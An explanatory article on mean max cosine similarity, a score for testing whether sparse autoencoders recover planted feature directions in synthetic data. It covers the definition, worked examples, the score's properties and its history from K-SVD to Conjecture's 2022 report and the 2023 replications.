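# Mean max cosine similarity as a score for recovering planted features

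## Planted features and the dictionaries that try to find them

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is a score for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. SAEs are small auxiliary networks that split a larger network's internal activity into parts which, researchers hope, each mean one thing. In a real network, nobody knows the right parts in advance, so researchers also train SAEs on artificial data built from directions they chose, and check whether the SAEs learned the same directions. MMCS is the cosine between each chosen direction and the closest learned one, averaged over the chosen directions.

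### Superposition and the missing answer key

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of d numbers, or a vector in d-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers often assume that properties of the input correspond to directions in this space, so that text in Arabic script, for example, moves the vector along one direction and a string of DNA letters moves it along another. Either the property or its direction is called a feature. At most d directions can be perpendicular to one another, so a layer can represent more than d features only if some of their directions are not perpendicular.

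In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it, for instance five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs, the networks stored the additional features by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

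A small example shows why it depends on sparsity (own calculation). Suppose five feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart, and one feature is active at strength 1. The resulting vector has a component of 1 along that feature's direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the two far ones. A readout that subtracts 0.31 and sets negative results to zero returns 0.69 for the active feature and zero for the other four. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, each lowers the other's reading by 0.81, so the readout returns zero for both and 0.31 for the inactive feature between them. Two or more features coincide on 81% of inputs if each is active half of the time, but on only about 2% if each is active 5% of the time. Interference is usually weaker in spaces with hundreds of dimensions because random directions there are nearly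 perpendicular, with a typical cosine that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d in d dimensions.

If real networks store features this way, looking at individual neurons won't reveal them. Researchers have to infer the feature directions from the activity alone, with no list of true features to check the result against. Elhage and colleagues offered three working definitions of a feature and warned against committing to any of them too early. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model and looked for a single measure of whether the autoencoder was working, but found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on several signs, including manual inspection and reconstruction error, and they describe toy models with a known ground truth as crucial to their early progress.

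*Sparse Transformer* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. It starts from a trained transformer, the usual architecture of language models, and uses the weight vectors of the transformer's neurons as the known answer. Each neuron supplies a "key", the input pattern that activates it, and a "value", the vector it adds to the network's running state when active. Most tests with a known answer, however, use data that never passed through a language model.

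### Synthetic data

The standard recipe is short. The experimenter picks G directions f₁, …, f_G, each of length 1, in a space of d dimensions, usually with G larger than d so that the data are in superposition. These are the planted features, also known as true features. Each data point is then a weighted sum of them:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_G f_G

The coefficients aᵢ are non-negative and sparse, meaning that most are zero for any given x. Each nonzero coefficient measures how strongly its feature is present. Elhage and colleagues set each coefficient to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise draw it uniformly between 0 and 1. The experimenter withholds the directions and coefficients from the autoencoder and gives it only the vectors x.

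Papers differ in how they generate the planted features and their activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) draws features at random from the unit sphere and uses two versions of the data. In the first, every feature is active with probability 0.00625. In the second, the probabilities span more than four orders of magnitude, so a few features are common and many are rare. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) uses coefficients between 1 and 2 and pairs some features so that the second can be active only if the first is. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the most realistic of the three, with features that tend to occur together, uneven frequencies, and trees of broader and narrower features, as in animal, dog and golden retriever.

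| | Dimensions (d) | Planted features (G) | Features per dimension | Active at once, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | 4 | 8 at most |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 32 | 20 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 21 | 34 |

All such data satisfy the autoencoder's central assumption that features are directions and vectors are sparse sums of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test for this reason. An autoencoder that fails on such data is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap, or what other structure the synthetic data lack.

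### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer of J units, the latents, and its output should equal its input. The computation has two halves. The encoder multiplies the input by a weight matrix, adds a bias, and passes the result through a function that turns most entries into zeros; this gives an activation zⱼ for each latent. The decoder then rebuilds the input as a sum

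x̂ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_J w_J

in which wⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. (Many versions add a fixed bias vector as well.) The form is the same as that of the recipe for the data, with zⱼ in the place of the hidden coefficient and wⱼ in the place of the planted feature. That likeness is the whole basis for hoping that the wⱼ will end up on the fᵢ. The set of learned directions is the dictionary, and J is its width.

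Each latent also has an encoder vector, which determines when it becomes active and can differ from its decoder vector. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made the two vectors the same by using one weight matrix for both the encoder and the decoder. Bricken and colleagues kept them separate and took the decoder column as the feature's direction. Below, a latent's direction means its decoder direction unless otherwise stated.

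Two devices keep the activations sparse. The older one combines the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, with a penalty in the training loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_J|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation, and the experimenter sets λ to balance the two. The penalty also makes activations too small. If a latent has exactly the right direction and its feature is present at strength a, the loss is lowest at z = a − λ/2 rather than at a (own calculation). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this shrinkage with the TopK function, which keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed. Several later designs recur in tests on planted data. BatchTopK applies the same selection across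 a batch of inputs, JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the input from nested portions of the dictionary as well as from the whole.

Both ReLU and TopK can leave dead latents, which never become active on any input. Under ReLU, a latent dies if its value before the function is negative for every input, and under TopK it can also die because k other latents always have larger values. Dead latents tend to stay dead because, where zⱼ is zero, a small change in the latent's weights doesn't change the output, so training has no signal for improving them. Gao and colleagues had up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct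 the remaining error. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trace much of the problem to the data. If the vectors share a large constant offset, a latent that points away from it starts out negative on every input. With identical settings, they found almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on the protein model AlphaFold3. Subtracting the mean vector beforehand removed the deaths caused by the offset. A dead latent contributes nothing to any reconstruction, but its decoder direction stays in the dictionary, which matters when comparing directions.

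### Comparing two sets of directions

After training, the experimenter has two sets of vectors, the G planted features and the J decoder directions. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, is the usual measure of how close a pair is. For example, suppose a planted feature is f = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A latent with direction (0.8, 0.6) also has length 1, and its dot product with f is 0.48 + 0.48, so the cosine is 0.96 and the angle is about 16°. For a latent along (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the angle is 53°. A latent along (3, 4) is five times as long as f but has a cosine of 1, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. A latent along (−0.6, −0.8) points the opposite way and has a cosine of −1. Even a high cosine allows a sizeable angle between the vectors. The angle is 18° at a cosine of 0.95 and 37° at 0.8, where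 the part of f at right angles to the latent has length 0.6 (own calculations).

Comparing the two matrices column by column fails because the order of the latents is arbitrary. Training starts from random weights, and swapping two latents in both the encoder and decoder leaves the output, the penalty and the loss unchanged. As noted in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, even a perfect dictionary may hold the planted features in a different order. For example, if the planted features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a dictionary that contains both in reverse order has a column-by-column squared error of 4, while one that has rotated both by 53°, and so has neither right, has an error of only 1.6 (own calculation).

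Length is arbitrary in a similar way. Doubling wⱼ and halving zⱼ leaves their product unchanged, and the reconstruction depends only on that product. Under an L1 penalty, this change also lowers the loss because the activations are smaller, so training would lengthen the decoder directions indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues normalise the dictionary vectors to prevent this. Cosine similarity ignores length whether or not the autoencoder has such a constraint. Sign is not arbitrary, because activations under ReLU cannot be negative, so a latent that points directly away from a planted feature cannot represent it.

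The two sets may also differ in size. Nobody knows G for a real network, so experimenters simulate this by making the dictionary too wide or too narrow. Plascencia trained 256 and 512 latents on 256 planted features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for their 16,384 features, arguing that dictionaries for language models are always narrower than the true set. The theoretical study *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts the true features as fully recovered if the autoencoder matches them up to a reordering and some extra dimensions that are always zero. A practical score must allow for the same differences and also give partial credit. MMCS does this by finding the closest latent to each planted feature, regardless of its position in the dictionary.

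Reconstruction error cannot replace such a score, although it is much easier to obtain and requires no knowledge of the planted features. A dictionary of 2d latents that point both ways along each coordinate axis can rebuild every vector without error, whatever the experimenter planted, because ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) = x₁ (own derivation). About half of its latents are active on every input, but requiring sparsity would not exclude all solutions of this kind. Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide autoencoder that reconstructs perfectly with a single active latent per input, by filling the space densely with latents, and has no structure at all. Trained autoencoders can also reconstruct well while recovering the planted features poorly. In Plascencia's main experiments, reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet for the median planted feature the best cosine in the dictionary averaged between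 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, and the latents were active roughly 10 to 28 times as densely as the planted features. Korznikov and colleagues compared four designs on their data with uneven frequencies. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the vectors, but the TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the planted features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

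## How the score is defined and what follows from the definition

Let F be the set of planted features f₁, …, f_G, and let D be the dictionary, whose latents have the decoder directions w₁, …, w_J. The mean max cosine similarity between them is

MMCS(F, D) = (1/G) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, wⱼ)

A planted feature's max cosine similarity (MCS) is its largest cosine similarity with any latent, and the score is the mean MCS over the G planted features. *Sparse Transformer* uses the same formula, with the neuron vectors of its language model in place of planted features.

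### A worked example

Suppose three planted features lie along the axes of a three-dimensional space: f₁ = (1, 0, 0), f₂ = (0, 1, 0) and f₃ = (0, 0, 1). Real tests usually have more features than dimensions, but this setup keeps the arithmetic short because each cosine is one coordinate of the latent. An autoencoder has learned four latent directions of length 1: w₁ = (1, 0, 0), w₂ = (0.6, −0.8, 0), w₃ = (0, 0.8, 0.6) and w₄ = (0.28, 0, −0.96). The cosines are as follows (own calculation, as are all later figures from this example).

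| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | Largest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| f₂ | 0.00 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| f₃ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.96 | 0.60 |
| Largest in column | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.28 | |

The MMCS is the mean of the last column, (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60)/3 = 0.80. This is the truth-to-learned score because it averages over true features.

The same table also gives the learned-to-truth score, in which each latent looks for its closest planted feature:

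MMCS(D, F) = (1/J) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(fᵢ, wⱼ)

The learned-to-truth score is the mean of the bottom row, (1.00 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.28)/4 = 0.67. The two scores differ because w₂ and w₄ are not the best match for any feature, so they don't affect the truth-to-learned score, but each adds a term to the learned-to-truth score. Removing these two latents would leave the truth-to-learned score at 0.80 and raise the learned-to-truth score to 0.90.

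### What the formula guarantees

Reordering the latents or the planted features doesn't change the score, because it only reorders the columns or rows of the table. Multiplying a latent by a positive number doesn't change the score either, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. Multiplying it by a negative number reverses the sign of every cosine in its column, which can change the score.

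Rotating F and D together also leaves the cosines unchanged, but stretching the space unevenly changes them. This happens when an experimenter rescales each coordinate of the data by a different amount before training. For example, doubling the second coordinate turns the planted feature (0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 1.6). If an autoencoder learns the new direction perfectly, the learned feature has a cosine of only 0.96 with the original planted feature, but a cosine of 1 if the experimenter rescales the planted feature in the same way (own calculation).

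The score equals 1 exactly when the dictionary contains every planted direction. No cosine is greater than 1, so the mean is 1 only if every MCS is 1, which requires a latent that points the same way as each planted direction. The dictionary may also contain any number of other directions, but a score of 1 is impossible if it has fewer latents than there are distinct planted directions.

That limit is severe in the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who recommend 4,096 latents for 16,384 planted features. If each latent matches a different feature exactly, a quarter of the features have an MCS of 1. The MCS of each remaining feature depends on how close it is to a feature in the dictionary. In this benchmark, the average planted feature has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour among all the others. The overall score is therefore at most about 0.25 ×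 1 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.36, even though every latent is correct (own calculation). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the 0.15 the "mean max absolute cosine similarity" of their features. Unlike MCS, it measures superposition by comparing the planted features with each other, and involves no autoencoder.

The formula picks the best latent for each true feature separately, so the same latent can be the best match for several features. In the example, w₃ is the best match for both f₂ and f₃. One-to-one matching uses each latent at most once and chooses the pairs that give the highest total cosine, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such assignment problems. The best pairing in the table matches f₁ with w₁ and f₂ with w₃, which leaves f₃ with w₂ at a cosine of 0, so the matched score is 0.60 instead of 0.80.

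When there are at least as many latents as features, one-to-one matching can't score higher than MMCS, because a feature's matched latent can't be closer than its closest latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) used both methods to compare autoencoders trained from different random starts on the language model Pythia-160M. Taking the maximum gave only slightly higher scores, and both methods showed very similar trends as width, sparsity and training time varied. One-to-one matching can score higher when there are fewer latents than features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average their matched cosines over the smaller of the two sets, so the dictionary of 4,096 exactly learned features would score 1 on their measure and about 0.36 on MMCS.

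Adding a latent can never lower the truth-to-learned score. Each feature's MCS is a maximum over all the latents, so an extra latent can only raise it or leave it unchanged, and the same is true of the mean. Adding an exact copy of an existing latent leaves the score unchanged, and adding a useless latent doesn't lower it. For the same reason, pooling the latents of two autoencoders gives a score at least as high as the higher of their two scores.

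This guarantee covers latents added to a fixed dictionary. Training a wider autoencoder from scratch produces a new set of directions, which may be worse. But it still has more chances to come close to each feature, so comparing different widths favours the wider one. *Sparse Transformer* avoids the problem by giving all its autoencoders 8,192 latents, the number of neurons in the layer under study.

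Adding a latent lowers the learned-to-truth score whenever the new latent's MCS is below the current average. If the average over J latents is s and the new latent has an MCS of m, the average becomes s + (m − s)/(J + 1).

### Signed or absolute cosine

The formula above uses the signed cosine, as does *Sparse Transformer*. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses it, with one-to-one matching, for a toy model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the absolute value, so a latent pointing exactly away from a planted feature counts as a perfect match. In the example, taking the absolute value raises the MCS of f₃ from 0.60 to 0.96, because w₄ has a cosine of −0.96 with f₃, and raises the MMCS from 0.80 to 0.92. The absolute score is never lower than the signed one, because it equals the signed score of a dictionary twice the size that contains each latent and its opposite, and adding latents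 cannot lower the score.

A sign flip is harmless if both the coefficients and the latents' activations can be negative, because a·f = (−a)·(−f), which means f and −f fit the data equally well. In the usual tests, including Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, neither can be negative, so a flipped latent is normally useless.

Autoencoders with a bias vector in the decoder are the one exception. Suppose a feature with direction f has strength 1 whenever it is present. The autoencoder can store f in the bias and use a latent with direction −f that is active only when the feature is absent. The output is then f when the feature is present and f − f = 0 when it is absent, so the reconstruction is exact, and the latent tracks the feature perfectly with a cosine of −1 (own derivation). Sparse training discourages this solution unless the feature is present on most inputs, because the latent is active whenever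 the feature is absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cap the base probability of any feature at 0.4, so such a latent would usually be active on more than half of the inputs.

Whether the score uses signed or absolute cosine hardly matters for a well-recovered feature, since the latent that represents it already has a high positive cosine. The choice matters more for poorly recovered features, whose closest latent in absolute terms may only have an incidental negative overlap. Such overlaps do occur. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), autoencoders with too many or too few latents active at once learned directions that mixed several planted features, and the paper's explanation involves both negative and positive components.

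### Encoder or decoder vectors

Decoder vectors are the natural ones to compare with the planted features because the reconstruction is built from them, just as the data is built from the features. An encoder vector only has to detect its feature, and the best vector for doing that need not point in the feature's direction.

An encoder can score below 1 even when the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. For example, the planted features f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. To measure f₁ without interference from f₂, an encoder vector must be perpendicular to f₂. The vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to f₂ and has a dot product of 1 with f₁, so it returns the exact strength of f₁ regardless of the strength of f₂. Likewise, (0, 1.25) returns the exact strength of f₂. An autoencoder with these encoder vectors, and with f₁ and f₂ as decoder vectors, reconstructs all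 the data perfectly. Its decoder scores 1, but its encoder scores only 0.80 because each encoder vector has a cosine of 0.8 with its feature (own calculation).

The gap also appears in trained autoencoders. *Sparse Transformer* scored an autoencoder against the vectors that the neurons write to the network, and got 0.465 using the decoder and 0.410 using the encoder. The choice between encoder and decoder disappears only if they share weights, as they do in Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoder.

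One could also ignore directions and compare when latents and features are active. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) considered this for two autoencoders trained on GPT-2 but used decoder cosine, which takes less compute and reflects a latent's effect on the reconstruction. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the two measures agreed closely (R² = 0.87). This supports using decoder cosine for good matches, but it is weaker evidence for poor matches, which also count in an average over all planted features.

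### Dead latents

MMCS computed from the decoder matrix includes any dead latents. Dropping them can lower the truth-to-learned score but never raise it, because each feature's best match is then chosen from fewer latents. If w₁ in the example were dead, including it would give a score of 0.80, with full credit for f₁, a feature the autoencoder cannot detect. Excluding it would make w₂ the best match for f₁ and lower the score to 0.67.

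The practical effect of this depends on where the dead latents lie. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) identified a group of dead latents whose encoder and decoder vectors were still nearly identical, as they had been at the start of training. Nearly all of them had a max cosine below 0.2 with the latents of another autoencoder. Latents like these would rarely be the best match for a feature that some live latent has learned, but they would lower the learned-to-truth score. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that some live latents in an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2, with about 262,000 latents, had a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, and that this neighbour was dead in every case. Removing a dead near-copy barely affects the truth-to-learned score, because the live latent next to it is almost as close to any feature.

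Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the number of dead latents separately, so readers can judge how much these might matter. Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the data, however, since one that does not activate on a small sample may activate on a larger one.

The reference set can have the same defect. In the language model of *Sparse Transformer*, 3.5% of the neurons are active on fewer than one input in a million, but the formula averages over all the neurons in the layer. If the layer has a typical share of these rarely active neurons, about 290 of the 8,192 vectors the autoencoder is supposed to recover almost never appear in its input. Missing them all would lower the score by at most 0.035 (own calculation).

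### The direction of the average

A phrase like "the MMCS between A and B" sounds symmetric and doesn't specify the direction of the comparison. This is a particular problem when both sets are learned, because neither is obviously the reference. For example, in *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups*, Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024) trained a single "Group-SAE" on several adjacent layers of a language model, instead of the usual one autoencoder per layer, to save computation. They used MMCS to check whether it had learned the same directions as the ordinary single-layer autoencoders.

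The later version of the paper states explicitly that the score averages over the latents of the single-layer autoencoder, each matched to its closest latent in the Group-SAE, and notes that this direction matters for interpretation. The score is highest when the Group-SAE's training included the layer in question. The formula in the first version averages over the latents of the Group-SAE instead.

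Both formulas use signed cosines between decoder vectors, and the two dictionaries have the same width, so a reader cannot tell from the score alone which dictionary's latents were averaged. The two averages measure different things, however. A Group-SAE has to divide its latents among several layers, and the latents it uses for other layers may have no counterpart in the single-layer autoencoder. These unmatched latents lower the average over the Group-SAE's latents but cannot lower the average over the single-layer latents, which measures how much of the original dictionary the shared one preserves.

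The planted features are a natural reference set, and papers usually average over them. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, compute the cosine between each planted feature and its nearest latent. A score is still ambiguous if its direction isn't stated, since a single table gives 0.80 in one direction and 0.67 in the other.

### A graded form of recall

In information retrieval, recall is the share of relevant items that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. For a dictionary, recall is the share of planted features that the autoencoder found, which requires a rule for when a feature counts as found. Plascencia requires a cosine of at least 0.95 with some latent. MMCS has no cut-off and scores each feature by its best cosine, so it is a graded form of recall. The learned-to-truth score is likewise a graded form of precision.

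MMCS equals recall averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1, provided that no MCS is negative (own derivation). A feature with an MCS of 0.8 counts as found at every cut-off from 0 to 0.8, which is 80% of the range, so averaging over the features gives the MMCS. In the example, recall is 1 for cut-offs up to 0.6, two thirds between 0.6 and 0.8, and one third from 0.8 to 1. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.80, the same as the MMCS calculated before.

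Most of that range is made up of thresholds too low to count as recovery, so MMCS can be far above recall at a strict threshold. In Plascencia's experiments, the share of planted features that reached a cosine of 0.95 averaged no more than 3.6% in any setting, and only 44 of 200 runs had any such feature. The median best cosines of 0.47 to 0.73 mentioned earlier look much better, but part of any such figure is due to chance, because even random directions have some positive cosine with their closest feature.

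Recall in this sense is computed over features, and each feature has the same weight however often it occurs. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the base probability of the most common feature (0.4) is 800 times that of the rarest (0.0005), but missing either one completely lowers the score by the same 1/G. Reconstruction error, by contrast, depends mostly on the common features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report a different precision and recall, which are computed over inputs and measure how reliably a latent becomes active when its closest feature is present.

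### Cost

Computing the score takes G × J cosines. Once all vectors are scaled to length 1, each cosine is a dot product that takes d multiplications and about as many additions, and a single matrix product gives all the cosines. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's recommended sizes require 16,384 × 4,096, or about 67 million, cosines, which take about 52 billion multiplications in 768 dimensions (own calculation). A modern graphics processor can do this in well under a second, while they report that training one autoencoder takes 15 to 20 minutes.

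Memory is the tighter limit for large dictionaries. The full table takes about 270 megabytes here at four bytes per entry, and it grows with the product of G and J. A program can avoid storing it by processing the latents in blocks and keeping only the largest cosine so far for each planted feature. If it also keeps the largest cosine for each latent, it can compute the learned-to-truth score in the same pass. One-to-one matching takes more computation because it also requires solving an assignment problem, and the time for that grows roughly with the cube of the number of vectors when the two sets are of similar size.

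## How the score became the usual one in 2022 and 2023

Signal-processing researchers were matching planted directions to their closest learned counterparts, and counting the nearly exact matches, long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) uses the same matching but averages the cosine similarities instead of counting matches. It spread through a small group of interpretability researchers in the year after a preliminary report of December 2022.

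### Counting recovered atoms

In signal processing, dictionary learning means finding a set of directions, called atoms, so that each signal in a dataset is a sum of a few of them. In 2006, Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published K-SVD, a widely used algorithm for this. It alternates between finding sparse coefficients for the current atoms and adjusting the atoms one at a time to reduce the remaining error.

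To test it, they drew 50 random atoms of length 1 in 20 dimensions and made 1,500 signals from them, each a combination of three atoms plus varying amounts of noise. K-SVD received only the signals. Afterwards they went through the 50 generating atoms, which correspond to planted features, found the learned atom d̃ closest to each generating atom d, and computed

1 − |d · d̃|

A value below 0.01 counted as a success. Because both atoms have length 1, a success required an absolute cosine above 0.99, or an angle of less than about 8° (own calculation). The absolute value is used because K-SVD allows negative coefficients. They ran 50 trials at each noise level and compared the number of successes with that of two earlier algorithms.

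Later papers kept the test almost unchanged. *Dictionary learning under global sparsity constraint* (2012) used the same threshold and called the share of successes the dictionary recovery rate. *ℓ₁-K-SVD* (2014) again planted 50 atoms in 20 dimensions, and counted an atom as recovered if its absolute cosine with any learned atom exceeded 0.99. With only 200 training signals, the paper's new algorithm recovered 40% of the atoms, while K-SVD and another algorithm recovered less than 20%.

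A count with a strict threshold scores a near miss the same as a complete failure. *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* (2017) therefore adds a second count at 0.90, for atoms that more data or more iterations might still recover. *Sparse representation of signals with the K-SVD algorithm*, which describes a reimplementation of the 2006 test, varies the threshold and counts the successes at each setting.

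MMCS uses no threshold. Suppose one dictionary matches half of the planted features exactly and has a best cosine of 0.30 with each of the others, while a second dictionary has a best cosine of 0.98 with every feature. At a threshold of 0.99, the first recovers 50% of the features and the second recovers none. Their MMCS values are 0.65 and 0.98, so the second now scores higher (own calculation). Near misses raise the second dictionary's average, but the first dictionary's average doesn't show that half of its matches were exact.

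Graded comparisons of dictionaries also predate 2022. Besides its count, *ℓ₁-K-SVD* reports a distance between 0 and 1 that is close to 0 when the learned dictionary closely matches the true one. *Frame-based Sparse Analysis and Synthesis Signal Representations and Parseval K-SVD* (2018) takes each element of one dictionary, finds its largest absolute cosine with the elements of another, and plots the distribution of 1 minus that value. Subtracting the mean of the plotted values from 1 would give the version of MMCS that uses absolute cosines.

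### The experiment of December 2022

While at the AI safety company Conjecture, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge brought MMCS into work on sparse autoencoders with *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They weren't sure that such a simple network would recover planted features, since it might have found other directions that reconstructed the data well. As theoretical grounds for optimism, they cited a textbook proof by Wright and Ma about recovery with an L1 penalty, and work by Whittington and colleagues on autoencoders with sparse, non-negative activations.

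They drew 512 planted features at random from the unit sphere in 256 dimensions, so G was twice d. Each data point had five active features on average, with coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To make the data more like a real network's, they gave the features correlated and unequal probabilities of being active. They took one sample from a normal distribution with random correlations between its 512 components, and used the normal cumulative distribution function to convert each component to a value between 0 and 1. Then they made these values decay exponentially along the list of features, and rescaled them to keep the average at five active features.

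They described the resulting features as correlated, but a reader commented that only the features' probabilities of being active were correlated, and they agreed in reply. Once those probabilities are fixed, whether one feature is active doesn't depend on whether another is. The experiment therefore tested recovery of features with unequal frequencies, but probably not of features that tend to occur together.

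The autoencoder had a ReLU encoder with a bias, and a decoder with columns of length 1 and no bias. In the main experiment it had 512 latents, one for each planted feature. The loss was

loss = (1/d)‖x − x̂‖² + (α/J)(|z₁| + … + |z_J|)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. MMCS was high for α between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a weaker penalty, too many latents were active, and the autoencoder could reconstruct the data well while recovering the planted features poorly. With a stronger penalty, too few were active.

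Multiplying this loss by d gives the form used earlier, with λ = αd/J, so the successful range corresponds to λ between 0.015 and 0.15. In this range, a latent with exactly the right direction would underestimate the strength of its feature by at most 0.075 (own calculation). This error is in the activations, so it doesn't affect MMCS, which compares only directions.

Recovery remained almost complete with dictionaries up to eight times as large as the planted set, so the width didn't have to be exact. Training autoencoders on noisy inputs also recovered the planted features in a simpler experiment, where the features were equally frequent and uncorrelated. MMCS was usually very slightly lower with this method, and the range of suitable noise levels was narrower than the range of suitable penalties in the basic method.

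Conjecture chose the score because it works with latents in any order and with sets of different sizes. The main weakness Sharkey, Braun and Millidge named is that it ignores redundant copies of a feature. They expected a better metric to become especially important in data with more varied correlations and frequencies, and said they would probably look for one if they continued the work.

They also worried that a cosine-based score would scale poorly to the dictionaries needed for realistic models. This has been less of a problem, because calculating the cosines takes far less time than training the autoencoder.

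### A readable scale

Tristan Hume, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, commented under Conjecture's post that his team at Anthropic had been working on the same problem. They had been using a similar score based on the length of the difference between two vectors. Their score allowed features of any length, but it lacked MMCS's understandable scale from 0 to 1, which Hume liked. He also noted that Anthropic had only tried synthetic data with uncorrelated, equally frequent features.

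For vectors of length 1, the two approaches contain the same information, because

‖f − w‖² = 2 − 2 cos(f, w)

For unit vectors, a cosine of 1 corresponds to a distance of 0, a cosine of 0.8 to 0.63, and a cosine of 0 to 1.41. Cosine and distance can disagree when the vectors differ in length. The latent (3, 4) has a cosine of 1 with the planted feature (0.6, 0.8) but is at a distance of 4 from it (own calculations). Since the length of a decoder vector is arbitrary, that distance is weak evidence of whether the autoencoder found the feature.

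Sharkey agreed in his reply that it was more intuitive to put the scale in the coefficients than in the features. Other readers had suggested using a trained network to put the features into superposition. He accepted that drawing the features at random might make the synthetic data less natural, but he wasn't sure that this mattered for the experiment.

### Replications in 2023

The first follow-up was *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides by the same team, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, on work done mainly in January and February 2023. They made the toy problem harder by keeping 512 features but reducing the dimensions to 64, so there were eight features per dimension instead of two. The features' frequencies now followed a power law instead of an exponential decay. The slides again used MMCS to show which combinations of penalty and dictionary size recovered the planted features.

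Outsiders couldn't run the original experiment because Conjecture's code was proprietary. On 2 June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs published *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* with public code. Two of the three measures they plotted were versions of MMCS, one comparing with the true features and the other with larger dictionaries. The third was the number of dead latents. They also mentioned replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

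Two weeks later, Robert Huben published an explainer of the 2022 report for readers new to the subject. He described the score step by step and questioned one of Conjecture's conclusions about comparing learned dictionaries, as discussed below.

### The diagonal bands

The replications corrected a mistake in how Conjecture had interpreted its plots. When Sharkey, Braun and Millidge plotted MMCS for many combinations of penalty and dictionary size, the boundary of the region with good recovery ran diagonally. They concluded that larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, which would mean searching over both settings together.

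A reader found this puzzling and argued that adding useless entries to a dictionary shouldn't change how strong a penalty the useful ones can tolerate, unless the loss contained some division by the number of entries. The factor α/J in the formula above is such a division. The reply confirmed this and defended it as practical, because it kept the size of the penalty term from varying widely with the size of the dictionary.

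Latents that never activate still count in J, so adding them weakens the penalty. Suppose five latents are active with a total activation of 2.5, and α is 0.1. With 512 latents, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.5/512, or about 0.0005. Adding 3,584 latents that never activate raises J to 4,096 without changing the total activation, so the penalty is an eighth as large. Restoring it requires an α of 0.8. By the same reasoning, the successful range of α, 0.03 to 0.3 for 512 latents, would become 0.24 to 2.4 for 4,096 (own calculation).

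In June 2023, while extending their replication to small transformers, Cunningham and Riggs reported that the diagonals followed a constant ratio of dictionary size to penalty, as a diagram by Huben showed. When they stopped dividing the penalty by the dictionary size, the same penalty worked across a broad range of sizes. The later paper by Cunningham and colleagues also uses an undivided penalty. Sharkey later regretted the division, writing that the total penalty should grow with the dictionary if the number of true features stays the same.

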